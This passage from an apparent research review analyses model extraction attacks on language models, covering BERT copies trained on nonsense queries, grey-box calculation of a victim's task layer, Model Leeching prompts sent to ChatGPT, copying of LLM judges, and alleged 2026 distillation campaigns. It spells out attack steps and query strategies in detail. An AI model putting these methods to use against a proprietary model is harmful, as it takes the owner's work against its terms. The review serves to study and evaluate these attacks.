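The gain was large for people in the news, moderate for bloggers and tiny for Trustpilot reviewers. When Chen and colleagues varied the architecture of the Trustpilot victim, success ranged from 61.9% to 64.0%. At the low end, the copy was no better than always guessing the most common value.

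More accurate copies did not reveal more private information, which counts against He, Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the victim's answers pass it on. The attack that inferred bloggers' age and gender succeeded 65.0% of the time with a copy that was 36.8% accurate, and 65.6% of the time with one that was 92.8% accurate. On news, the copy made with the fewest queries was the least accurate but revealed slightly more than the others.

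Fine-tuning BERT on similar texts may be enough to make these attributes easier to infer from its vectors, regardless of the victim's answers. A copy trained on the same texts with labels from another source would show whether this is so, but neither version of the study included one.

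## How much of the success came from the attacker's own pretrained model?

The main alternative to restricted outputs as an explanation for the copy's success is that pretraining had already given the copy most of what it needed. Krishna and colleagues suspected this from the outset and tested it by changing the model that the copy started from.

### Larger and better base models

They first tried BERT-base and BERT-large on each side, with queries made from Wikipedia text:

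| Victim | Copy | MultiNLI accuracy | SQuAD F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | BERT-large | 77.8% | 86.1 |
| BERT-base | BERT-large | 76.3% | 84.2 |
| BERT-base | BERT-base | 75.7% | 83.0 |
| BERT-large | BERT-base | 72.5% | 81.2 |

In rows with the same victim, the larger copy always did better, by about five points against BERT-large and about one against BERT-base. The BERT-base copy learned more from BERT-base than from BERT-large, even though BERT-large was presumably the better model. Two models that start from the same pretrained weights may produce similar outputs for nonsense inputs, which would make the victim's answers easier to learn.

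The attacker's base model does not have to match the victim's, though. Krishna and colleagues also copied the BERT-large question answerer with XLNet-large, a stronger pretrained model. In each row of the next table, both models learned from the same questions and answers, so only the base model differs.

| Training data | BERT-large F1 | XLNet-large F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Real questions, human answers | 90.6 | 92.8 |
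| Wikipedia passages, nonsense questions | 86.1 | 89.2 |
| Random words, nonsense questions | 79.1 | 80.9 |

XLNet's lead was about as large on real questions as on nonsense ones, so it seems to be better at reading comprehension in general rather than at copying in particular. The attacker benefits either way. Later attempts to imitate ChatGPT also depended heavily on the base model.

The choice between BERT-base and BERT-large hardly affected accuracy when He and colleagues copied news-topic classifiers. They sent real news articles instead of nonsense, and sorting news into four topics is probably easier than inference. Either difference could explain why the choice of model mattered so little.

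### A copy with no pretrained language model

Krishna and colleagues then trained a copy from scratch, using QANet, a question answering network with 1.3 million parameters that all start at random values. They ran it with and without GloVe, a public list of word vectors. GloVe gives each word one fixed vector whatever the context, so it supplies some knowledge of words but none of sentences. These are the F1 scores on SQuAD:

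| Training data | With GloVe | Without GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Real questions, human answers | 79.6 | 70.6 |
| Real questions, BERT-large's answers | 79.5 | 70.3 |
| Wikipedia passages, nonsense questions | 58.9 | 54.0 |
| Random words, nonsense questions | 55.9 | 43.2 |

The first two rows differ only in who answered the questions, and the scores are almost the same, so QANet could learn about as well from the victim's answers as from human ones. Replacing the real questions with nonsense ones about Wikipedia passages lowered QANet's score by 20.6 points, but BERT-large's by only 4.5.

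A score of 58.9 is still far above chance, and close to the 61.2 that BERT-large reached in Sugawara and colleagues' experiment, where the input showed which words matched but not what they meant. A copy may learn little more from nonsense questions than how to match words and types of answer, and much of the rest may come from pretraining.

This experiment does not fully isolate the effect of pretraining, because QANet also differs from BERT-large in design and is a tiny fraction of its size. A cleaner test would be to start BERT-large from random weights. Researchers have run the equivalent test on image classifiers. In *Thief, Beware of What Get You There* (2021), copies did much worse when they started from random weights than from pretrained ones, even when the copy had the victim's architecture and the attacker sent the victim's own training images. *Evaluating Query Efficiency and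 Accuracy of Transfer Learning-based Model Extraction Attack* (2025) also reports that pretraining the copy helps, most of all when the attacker sends few queries.

The image studies conflict on whether the victim must be pretrained too. The attack in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) became less effective when the victim was trained from scratch. But in *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025), pretrained copies scored well even when the victim had no pretraining and a different architecture.

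### When the attacker knows the encoder

If the victim is a public encoder with a small private layer on top, an attacker may be able to calculate the private layer and skip most of the training. *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues, 2021) calls this a grey-box attack because the attacker knows part of the model.

In the simplest case, the developer leaves the encoder unchanged and trains only the task layer. The encoder turns a text into a vector h of d numbers, and the task layer computes a score for each label:

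z = Wh + b

For each label, W holds d weights and b holds one constant. The attacker can run the public encoder on the same text to get h, and the API returns z, so only W and b are unknown.

Suppose that d is 2 and one label's score is w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + b. The attacker sends three texts whose vectors happen to be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the API returns scores of 4, −1 and 2:

- w₁ + b = 4
- w₂ + b = −1
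- w₁ + w₂ + b = 2

Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives b = 1, so w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −2. In general, each label has d + 1 unknowns. Each query gives one equation for every label, so d + 1 queries are enough. BERT-base produces vectors of 768 numbers, so 769 queries are enough.

The queries must produce independent equations, meaning that none follows from the others. The attacker doesn't have to design texts for this, since vectors scattered at random are independent with probability 1. Rounding errors can spoil an exact solution, so Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues usually collect more equations than they need and find the values that fit them best.

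Most APIs that return numbers give probabilities instead of raw scores. Adding the same amount to every label's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they cannot reveal W and b exactly. They do reveal the differences between labels:

log pᵢ − log p₁ = zᵢ − z₁ = (wᵢ − w₁) · h + (bᵢ − b₁)

The attacker sets the first label's weights and constant to zero and solves for the others. The resulting layer has different parameters from the victim's but gives identical probabilities, and the method takes no extra queries. The method would not work with hard labels, because they provide no numbers to put in the equations.

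This is essentially what Tramèr and colleagues did to logistic regression, with the encoder's vector in place of the raw input. It breaks down when the developer fine-tunes the encoder as well, as developers normally do. The victim then computes a different h from the public encoder, and the attacker's equations are slightly or badly wrong. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues measured both cases with BERT-base, using real sentences from each task as queries:

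| Task | Victim's encoder | Queries | Victim's accuracy | Copy's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Unchanged | 769 | 75% | 100% |
| SST-2 | Fine-tuned | 1,821 | 91% | 83% |
| MultiNLI | Unchanged | 1,536 | 43% | 100% |
| MultiNLI | Fine-tuned | 3,456 | 83% | 44% |

The victims that were copied perfectly performed poorly. On MultiNLI, where guessing scores about 33%, the victim with the unchanged encoder scored only 43%, though its task layer had little training, so a developer could probably do somewhat better. Fine-tuning made the victims useful and also protected them from this attack, a little on sentiment and almost completely on inference. When the researchers varied the strength of fine-tuning, agreement fell steadily from 100% as the encoder moved further from the public version.

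So, at least for natural language inference, the public pretrained model did not already contain the victim's ability in a form that one extra layer could use. It helps the attacker because it learns quickly.

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues also combined the two methods. They trained a copy in the usual way, used its encoder to estimate the victim's vectors, and replaced the copy's task layer with one calculated from the answers they already had. They tried this on six kinds of pretrained model and three tasks. With a query budget 10% the size of the victim's training set, it helped in nearly all of the 18 cases, but by at most three points of accuracy. With 1,024 or 1,536 queries it more often hurt, probably because the copied encoder was not yet close enough to the victim's.

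### Abilities the victim never had

The clearest evidence that a copy benefits from its own pretraining comes from Keskar and colleagues, who made multilingual copies of an English-only model. The victim was RoBERTa-large fine-tuned on MultiNLI, which returned only hard labels. They sent it about 392,000 pairs of gibberish English sentences and used the labels to fine-tune XLM-R, a model pretrained on text in more than 100 languages. They then tested the copy on human translations of inference questions. The table compares its accuracy with that of XLM-R trained on the real English data.

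| Test language | Real English data | Gibberish queries | Gibberish, then 5% of the real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.1% | 77.0% | 86.2% |
| Spanish | 85.1% | 71.8% | 81.3% |
| Chinese | 80.2% | 67.6% | 76.3% |
| Swahili | 73.9% | 60.9% | 68.7% |
| Urdu | 73.8% | 60.3% | 68.3% |

The attacker sent the victim no Swahili sentences, so the copy's knowledge of Swahili came entirely from its own pretraining. It learned what entailment and contradiction are from the victim's outputs. Training on gibberish lowered scores by 12 to 15 points in each of the 15 languages tested, so whatever the copy failed to learn about the task in English was also missing in the other languages.

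The last column shows that about 20,000 real, labelled English pairs recovered much of the loss. Keskar and colleagues did not train a model on those pairs alone, so it is unclear how much the gibberish still contributed.

Larger base models also produced much better copies. On a separate set of English questions, copies based on RoBERTa scored 84.3% with the large version and 74.8% with the smaller one. Copies based on XLM-R scored 78.6% and 69.0%.

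Keskar and colleagues tried to explain why gibberish queries work at all by measuring how far their vectors in pretrained RoBERTa were from those of real inference questions. Gibberish and unseen real questions were about equally far from the training data, which suggests that the encoder treats them alike. This is weak evidence, because inputs at similar distances can still differ in many ways. Krishna and colleagues trained a classifier that used their victim model's internal vectors to tell real inputs from nonsense almost perfectly.

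### The same pretraining, very different results

If pretraining were the whole explanation, copies with the same pretrained base should succeed to a similar degree on different tasks. They do not. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues' experiments include ordinary copies of BERT-base victims, made with BERT-base and Wikipedia queries:

| Task | Labels | Victim's accuracy | Copy, 1,536 queries | Copy, 10% of training set |
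|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2 | 92.4% | 87.3% | 88.5% |
| AG News | 4 | 95.5% | 87.6% | 89.7% |
| MultiNLI | 3 | 84.6% | 37.5% | 70.6% |

With 1,536 queries, the sentiment and news copies were already good, but the inference copy was barely better than guessing. The number of labels does not explain the difference, since news has more labels than inference. Inference requires comparing two sentences, and the copy apparently could not learn that from 1,536 altered Wikipedia sentences.

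Some pretrained models also failed where others succeeded. ALBERT, a lighter relative of BERT, reached only 40.6% as a copy of an ALBERT inference model, even with 39,270 queries. The COVID-19 vocabulary also reduced Keskar and colleagues' copy to chance, although the copy's pretraining had not changed.

In *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023), Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues put more weight on how closely the attacker's queries resemble the victim's training data. They queried a BERT-base natural language inference model with a random tenth of its own training inputs, about 39,000 sentence pairs, and produced a copy that was 77.9% accurate. Using half of the inputs raised the copy's accuracy to 81.9%, compared with the victim's 83.6%. The copy made with 39,270 Wikipedia queries, shown in the table above, scored about seven points lower than the copy made with a tenth of the training inputs,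 although its victim was slightly more accurate.

Shafran and colleagues also found that copies learned about equally well and equally fast from the victim's probabilities, its hard labels and the original human labels. They think the victim only labels the data, which an attacker who already has realistic questions could pay people to do. This is a fair objection to claims that copying is cheap, but it applies less to the attacks on sentiment classifiers, where Wikipedia sentences worked nearly as well as real reviews.

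### Copying without pretraining

Translation is the strongest evidence that an attacker can succeed without a pretrained model. Wallace and colleagues copied the Google, Bing and Systran translation systems without a pretrained language model, and their copies came close to the originals. The small text classifiers that Pal and colleagues copied before BERT are further evidence, since they used at most ready-made word vectors.

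In both cases the attacker made up for the missing pretraining with large numbers of real sentences. QANet, which also lacked pretraining, learned well from BERT-large's answers to real questions but badly from its answers to nonsense. Llama 3, which was pretrained, improved greatly after only 16 of GPT-3.5's translations. Pretraining seems to let an attacker succeed with fewer or worse queries.

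The victim's quality also seems to matter more when the copy is trained from scratch. Each translation copy was about as good as the system it learned from. In their later privacy study, He and colleagues used BERT-base to copy six Trustpilot review classifiers with accuracies from 85.5% to 87.2%. The copies scored between 85.2% and 86.1%, and the most accurate victim did not produce the best copy. The copies' accuracy may have depended more on BERT and the queries than on which victim supplied the labels, though the victims were too similar for this to be a strong test.

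Predictable outputs may have made translation easy to copy without pretraining, but the amount of training data may also explain the success. Each translated sentence contains far more information than a label, and the attackers collected millions of them. It is unclear whether a translation model that starts from random weights could learn from a victim's answers to gibberish.

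## Does the contrast hold for general-purpose language models?

Each of the victims described so far did a single task, whereas ChatGPT and its successors can do all of those tasks and also write open-ended text. An attacker who wants only one of these abilities can ask for answers in a form that leaves little room for variation, as Dai and colleagues did with hate speech, but copying all of them requires learning from free text.

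### ChatGPT as a question answerer

In *Model Leeching* (2023), Birch, Hackett and colleagues copied ChatGPT's ability to answer SQuAD questions. They sent gpt-3.5-turbo each passage and question with four rules:

1. Give only the exact answer as it appears in the passage, with no explanation.
2. Add the sentence that contains the answer.
3. Put both in a fixed format that a program can read.
4. Reply "UNSURE" if you cannot answer.

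The first rule restricts ChatGPT to the same kind of output as a BERT question answerer. The second rule reveals where the answer is in the passage, which the attacker needs to train a model that predicts where an answer starts and ends.

The researchers sent about 100,000 questions over 48 hours, at a cost of $50. One in six failed because of an API error or a faulty reply. They trained copies on 76,130 of the remaining answers and kept 7,205 for testing. The best of six copies started from RoBERTa-large:

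| Comparison | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with SQuAD's reference answers | 74 | 87 |
| Copy with SQuAD's reference answers | 75 | 87 |
| Copy with ChatGPT's answers | 73 | 87 |

The copy was as good as ChatGPT at this task, but ChatGPT was not an especially good SQuAD model. Krishna and colleagues' BERT-large victim scored 83.9 on exact match and 90.6 on F1, though on different test questions. ChatGPT's prompt included no sample answers to show how much text SQuAD's crowdworkers highlighted, which would explain why it trailed BERT-large by more on exact match than on F1.

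Birch and colleagues also trained the same six base models on SQuAD's human answers. These controls were about as accurate as the copies, but the copies agreed more with ChatGPT, by up to 10% on exact match and 5% on F1. The copies had therefore learned some patterns specific to ChatGPT's answers as well as the task.

The attack was easier than Krishna and colleagues' attack with nonsense questions, because it used SQuAD's real questions. Anyone who has those questions also has the human answers, so Shafran and colleagues' objection that the victim only labels the attacker's data fully applies. ChatGPT's labels were cheap, though, while Birch and colleagues estimate that a commercial labelling service would have charged $3,600. Nonsense questions might have worked badly, since ChatGPT could have answered "UNSURE" to most of them, much as the SQuAD 2.0 model declined to answer.

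They then used the copy to prepare an attack on ChatGPT, in which they added a false but grammatical sentence to a passage to mislead the model. One passage reported a research centre's finding that the Amazon forest could survive only three years of drought. The added sentence attributed a similar prediction about the "Bezos forest" to Stark Industries, a fictional company. When asked who had made the prediction about the Amazon, both ChatGPT and the copy answered "Stark Industries".

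Such sentences fooled the copy 28% of the time and ChatGPT 26%. When the researchers generated more variants and sent ChatGPT the ones that worked best on the copy, its error rate under attack rose by 11%. They did not test whether choosing variants with a model trained on human answers would work as well, so the gain may not have depended on copying ChatGPT.

### Copying a judge

Developers increasingly use language models to grade the answers of other models, and some use the grades to train new models. In *JudgeStealer*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to copy this grading ability. A judge has to assess open-ended text, but its own output is restricted to a score from 1 to 10, a choice between two responses, or a ranking of several.

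The attack works as follows:

1. **Collect material.** The attacker takes instructions from public datasets and gets three responses to each from a pool of 25 language models.
2. **Choose what to send.** The attacker favours instructions and responses that differ from those already sent, or on which the current copy is uncertain or biased. The copy is biased if, for instance, it gives a response a higher score after the attacker adds empty padding, or changes its preference when two responses swap places.
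3. **Ask for scores.** The victim scores each response, and the copy trains on the scores. If the victim gave an 8, the training target also assigns a little probability to nearby scores such as 7 and 9, because they are smaller mistakes than a 2.
4. **Derive the other judgements.** If one response got an 8 and another a 5, the first is better. The attacker turns the scores into comparisons and rankings in this way, without further queries, and trains the copy on all three kinds of judgement.

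The last step relies on the judge being consistent. Comparisons derived from scores matched the judge's direct comparisons 88.7% of the time on average across the victim models.

The table shows how often the copies agreed with four victims on instructions from one of the two datasets. The copies started from Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. The figures in brackets are for a simpler attack that chose instructions at random and asked the victim for each kind of judgement separately.

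| Victim | Same score | Within one point | Better of two | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 36.1% (20.8%) | 61.0% (38.4%) | 78.3% (42.3%) | 63.5% (62.8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.0% (37.6%) | 67.0% (57.7%) | 81.3% (77.2%) | 60.3% (64.7%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 35.3% (30.0%) | 64.0% (57.3%) | 85.8% (79.4%) | 71.0% (70.0%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.0% (28.0%) | 73.3% (56.0%) | 87.0% (82.9%) | 71.7% (70.0%) |

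Sun and colleagues report a best accuracy of 73.3% for scoring, but this counts any score within one point of the victim's. The copy gave exactly the same score only 54.0% of the time, and 36.1% in the attack on GPT-5.4. These copies agreed with their victims much less often than the sentiment copies did, even though there were only ten possible scores. As with BoolQ's yes/no questions, having few possible outputs did not make the task easy to copy.

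The copies did better at picking the stronger of two responses, with 87.0% agreement. They learned this from converted scores, which match direct comparisons only about 89% of the time, so 87.0% may be close to the limit for this method. But the main results do not include scores for the small model before training. It could already follow instructions, and some of the agreement may come from an existing ability to judge quality.

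Very few queries were enough for a rough copy. With half a percent of the available instructions, the copy scored within one point of GPT-5.4 about half the time and picked the same winner in over 70% of pairs. Larger copies, up to 32 billion parameters, generally agreed more with the victim, but agreement on pairs improved little beyond four billion.

The copy also improved when GPT-5.4 explained its reasoning before giving a score and the attacker trained the copy on both. On the same instructions as in the table, agreement within one point rose from 61.0% to 66.7%, agreement on pairs from 78.3% to 88.6%, and agreement on rankings from 63.5% to 74.8%. Free text from the victim seems to have helped the attacker copy a restricted answer. Alternatively, the copy may judge better when it reasons first. A third model, Qwen3-8B, also wrote the explanations for the comparisons and rankings, and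 may have contributed some of the improvement.

### Narrow and broad imitation of ChatGPT

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, several groups fine-tuned open models on its answers and announced that the results were nearly as good as ChatGPT. The developers of one such model, Vicuna, claimed 90% of ChatGPT's quality. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether such imitations were as good as they seemed. Wallace had led the attack on commercial translation systems three years earlier.

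They fine-tuned LLaMA, a family of models from Meta, on two kinds of data. For narrow imitation, they had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers similar to ten from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. A typical question was "when did the first harry potter movie come out?", with the answer "2001". For broad imitation, they gathered conversations and answers that people had already posted online or collected for research, including about 50,000 conversations with ChatGPT, 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from public chat channels. This data covered many subjects, including programming.

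The table shows scores on Natural Questions. The models received no passage to search, so they had to know the answers.

| Training data | LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | LLaMA, 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None from ChatGPT | 17 | 20 |
| Broad | 10 | 15 |
| Narrow | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Narrow imitation closed seven of the larger model's eleven points of difference, while broad imitation lowered its score by five.

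Yet people liked the broad imitations. About 70 crowdworkers compared answers to 255 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and rated around 70% of the best imitation's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends. Gudibande and colleagues put this down to style. They measured how closely the imitations followed ChatGPT's way of answering, and used a second answer from ChatGPT to the same prompt as a rough upper limit:

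| Measure | LLaMA | Imitation | ChatGPT's second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Adds a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Word overlap with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

Two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt had a word overlap of only 49.2, so an open-ended prompt determines the wording only loosely. Against that baseline, the imitation model came close to ChatGPT on every measure of style the researchers used.

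The content was much worse. Asked how one family of machine learning algorithms improves on an older one, both the imitation model and ChatGPT wrote an introduction, a list of differences and a conclusion. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, but every difference the imitation model listed was wrong. Broad imitation also did not improve accuracy on the programming test or on a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, even with more data. Switching to a larger base model did improve accuracy.

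Gudibande and colleagues attribute this to language models getting most of their knowledge from pretraining, with fine-tuning mainly teaching them how to use it. ChatGPT had learned far more from pretraining than LLaMA had, and the imitation data was perhaps a thousandth the size of a pretraining set. Training on answers that require knowledge the base model lacks may even teach it to guess confidently.

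This also explains why narrow imitation worked. Six thousand questions can cover only a small fraction of the facts in Natural Questions, so LLaMA probably knew many of the answers already and learned to give them in the expected form. Llama 3's rapid improvement in translation after 16 examples seemed to follow a similar pattern.

The drop in the broad models' scores may exaggerate what they lost. Natural Questions gives credit only for an exact match with a reference answer, so a model that has learned to write conversational paragraphs can answer correctly and still fail. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that the conversational training data conflicts with the tests. The comparison also can't separate the effect of a narrow task from the effect of short, predictable answers, because the narrow data covered one kind of question and had answers of a few words, while the broad data covered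 many subjects and had long answers.

They contrast their result with earlier attacks, where they say attackers trained copies from scratch and the victim's only secret was its training data. That is true of the translation attacks but not the BERT ones. The contrast still holds for BERT, but for a different reason: the victim's pretrained base model was public, while ChatGPT's was not.

These experiments are partly dated, since LLaMA with 13 billion parameters is a weak model by the standards of 2026. Gudibande and colleagues expected imitation to work better with a stronger base model, and wrote that a group whose base model was as good as its rival's could easily copy the rival's manner. They also listed methods they had not tried, including selecting queries more carefully and using the victim's feedback to train the copy by reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying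 tasks and receiving scores.

### Six attacks on the same model

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, compared six attacks under matched conditions. Each attack used 1,000 queries to try to copy Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, starting from the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Meta had already trained both models to follow instructions. Most of the attacks drew their queries from a common pool. Four fifths of that pool came from real conversations with chatbots, and the rest came from public tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge and common sense.

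The researchers measured accuracy on six standard tests. They also measured how closely the copy's free-text answers to 3,000 other prompts agreed with the victim's. For this they used BERTScore, which matches words by their vectors and so gives credit for similar meanings. On their scale, identical texts score 1 and unrelated texts about 0.

| Attack | What the copy learns from | Accuracy | Similarity |
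|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | The victim's full responses | 61.10% | 0.337 |
| Model Leeching | Only the short answer, taken out of each response | 61.05% | 0.073 |
| QEDKS | Full responses to template questions and follow-ups | 59.10% | 0.349 |
| SODA | Pairs of responses, with the victim's preferred to the copy's | 61.12% | 0.338 |
| GAD | A second network that learns to tell the two models' responses apart | 55.80% | 0.148 |
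| LoRD | The victim's responses and the copy's own attempts | 57.41% | 0.289 |

Kim and Rush developed SeqKD for translation, and the Model Leeching row applies Birch and colleagues' approach to many tasks. The two attacks produced equally accurate copies on average, but the copies trained on short answers scored higher on exam questions (63.4% against 58.6%) and lower on school mathematics (77.5% against 84.8%), where the working matters. This suggests that short answers are enough to transfer the victim's abilities, while full responses also transfer its way of writing.

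That reading assumes that the copies got their abilities from the victim. Liu and colleagues do not report how accurate Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was before any attack, but their results with fewer queries provide a good estimate. With 100 queries, the SeqKD settings allow at most four updates of the copy's weights, so that copy should be almost the same as Llama before the attack.

| Attack | Accuracy with 100 / 1,000 / 10,000 queries | Similarity with 100 / 1,000 / 10,000 queries |
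|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.70 / 61.10 / 60.54 | 0.343 / 0.337 / 0.139 |
| Model Leeching | 61.68 / 61.05 / 56.30 | 0.337 / 0.073 / −0.009 |
| QEDKS | 59.88 / 59.10 / 57.69 | 0.350 / 0.349 / 0.350 |
| SODA | 60.86 / 61.12 / 61.44 | 0.344 / 0.338 / 0.159 |

All four copies were about 60% to 62% accurate after 100 queries. Increasing this to 10,000 queries raised SODA's accuracy by 0.6 points and lowered that of the other three. The small Llama model therefore seems able to reach nearly 61% without any copying, so the tie between short answers and full responses shows little about which transfers more ability.

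The similarity scores have the same problem. After 100 queries, every copy scored about 0.34 or 0.35, including the one trained on short answers. Two assistants from the same company and model family probably write alike before any copying. At 1,000 queries, training on full responses had preserved this resemblance, while training on short answers had removed most of it. Model Leeching also used a learning rate ten times that of SeqKD and went through the data twice instead of once, so it probably changed the copy much more.

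A second pair of models supports this interpretation. The copies started from Qwen2.5-7B, which Alibaba had not trained to follow instructions, and the victim was the larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. After training on 1,000 full responses, the SeqKD copy had a similarity to the victim of −0.019, compared with 0.337 for the Llama copy, which started from a model already trained as an assistant.

For this pair, Liu and colleagues do report a result for the untrained model, which gave the same answer as the victim on 27.8% of 508 multiple-choice questions. The SeqKD copy agreed with the victim on 25.2%, the SODA copy on 25.4% and the QEDKS copy on 46.7%, so only the QEDKS copy had moved closer to the victim. Alibaba's own instruction-following version of the small model, which was not used in the attack, agreed on 70.5%, so an attacker would have got a better match by downloading it.

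The results with larger query budgets do not show whether more free text would help. With 10,000 queries, the SeqKD and SODA copies had begun to repeat themselves, and over 40% of the four-word sequences in their answers were repeats. This looks more like a training fault than a limit on what a copy can learn from the victim's answers.

LoRD, which Liang and colleagues had used to copy GPT-3.5's translations, is meant to improve on plain imitation. Developers train chatbots partly on judgements of the chatbots' own answers, and LoRD trains the copy in a similar way. The copy writes several candidate answers, LoRD uses the victim's answer as a guide to which are better, and training makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. In Liang and colleagues' tests with 16 German-to-English queries, LoRD scored about four BLEU points higher than SimPO, an existing method of training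 on preferences, but the two scored equally on BERTScore.

Other teams got poor results with LoRD. In the benchmark, it was less accurate than SeqKD and less similar to the victim. In one of Sun and colleagues' tests on GPT-5.4, the LoRD copy gave the victim's exact score 14.7% of the time, compared with 25.0% for the simple attack. These teams may have tuned LoRD less carefully than its inventors did. Liu and colleagues also started LoRD from the untrained model, while SODA started from a copy that had already learned from the victim's responses. So far, though, the evidence that LoRD works better than plain imitation comes mainly from its inventors.

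### The campaigns alleged in 2026

All of these experiments used about 100,000 answers or fewer. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese AI companies collected far more from its Claude models:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions |
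| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, programming, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and tool use |

Anthropic attributes the campaigns to the companies with high confidence, based on account and network data. It says DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which would produce training data for a reasoning model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax allegedly redirected almost half its queries to that model within 24 hours.

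Similar accusations followed. Lawfare reports that Google cited an attack of 100,000 queries on its Gemini models. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the White House warned in April that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost.

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024 (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*; NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). For example, Moonshot allegedly used GPT-4o's answers to train Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5's to train Kimi K3.

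The agencies say DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on answers from other models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But those two came out months after the original R1, so their answers could have been used only to train later versions.

In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry calls the accusations groundless and describes distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies also use. In Xinhua's account, the spokesperson does not address the number of queries or the individual companies. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, reports a separate rejection by the foreign ministry.

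The ministry's point about American companies has some support. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) mentions a press report that the American company Thinking Machines used other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its Inkling model. Kimi's weights are open to download, so this differs from querying a closed model against its owner's terms.

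If the American accounts are broadly right, it is feasible to collect free text from a closed model on a very large scale. Gudibande and colleagues used at most 150 million tokens, so billions of tokens would be more than ten times as much. They thought that matching ChatGPT broadly would take an enormous and varied dataset, and doubted that anyone would find this worthwhile. The accused companies apparently found something similar worthwhile, and they had much stronger base models than LLaMA to train.

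How much their models gained is less clear. Anthropic says that these companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but does not measure how much. The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the companies' strategy. But the amount of data a company collects does not show how much its model learned from it, as the benchmark's flat accuracy scores illustrate. Tom's Hardware describes distillation's role in the success of DeepSeek and Kimi K3 as speculation.

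To measure the gain, someone would have to train the same model with and without the victim's answers and compare the results. Only the accused companies could do this for their own models. Their own pretraining data, researchers and computing power could each also account for part of their progress.

Also, not all of the alleged queries were attempts at imitation. Anthropic says that the companies wanted either good responses to train on directly or large numbers of new tasks for reinforcement learning. A model that practises on tasks written by Claude can get better at programming without learning to answer as Claude does. DeepSeek's grading requests used Claude to produce scores, which is close to the narrow ability that Sun and colleagues copied. These uses resemble the untested approaches that Gudibande and colleagues listed more than the imitation they found inadequate.

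The choice of targets may also have helped. Programming and tool use involve open-ended output, but a developer can often run a program to see whether it works and discard the failures before training. This is much harder with an essay or a piece of advice. A company that selects answers this way wants a capable model and has little reason to care whether the model agrees with Claude.

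## Why does a restricted or predictable output make a model easier to copy?

The idea that restricted or predictable outputs make a model easier to copy combines four separate claims. A model might be easy to copy because:

- it has few possible outputs,
- the input leaves little doubt about the output,
- it handles a narrow range of inputs and needs few skills, or
- anyone can easily check whether the copy has succeeded.

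These properties often occur together, which makes it hard to tell which of them matters. But some of the models researchers have copied have only some of these properties. The entries below are rough judgements rather than measurements.

| Model | Possible outputs | Does the input fix the output? | Range | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment classifier | 2 | Mostly | Narrow | Easy |
| Yes/no question answerer | 2 | Mostly | Wide: questions on any subject | Easy |
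| SQuAD question answerer | Thousands | Mostly | Wide, but word matching goes a long way | Easy |
| Translation system | Practically unlimited | Largely | Huge vocabulary, one skill | Approximate |
| General chatbot | Practically unlimited | Loosely | Very wide | Hard |

The sentiment classifier and the yes/no model are a useful pair, because both choose between two outputs but need very different skills.

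### Few possible outputs

An answer chosen from n possibilities carries at most log₂ n bits of information, where one bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. A sentiment label carries at most 1 bit, and an inference label, with three options, at most 1.6. A passage of 120 words contains 120 × 121 / 2 = 7,260 stretches of consecutive words, so an answer span from it carries at most 12.8 bits.

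Suppose a translation system outputs 25 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,768, which is 2¹⁵. Each token then carries up to 15 bits, and the whole translation up to 375. The actual amount is lower because nearly all sequences of 25 tokens are gibberish.

Multiplying by the number of queries gives the most that each attacker could have learned from the answers alone:

| Attack | Queries | Limit per answer | Limit for all answers |
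|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ yes/no | 9,427 | 1 bit | 1.2 kilobytes |
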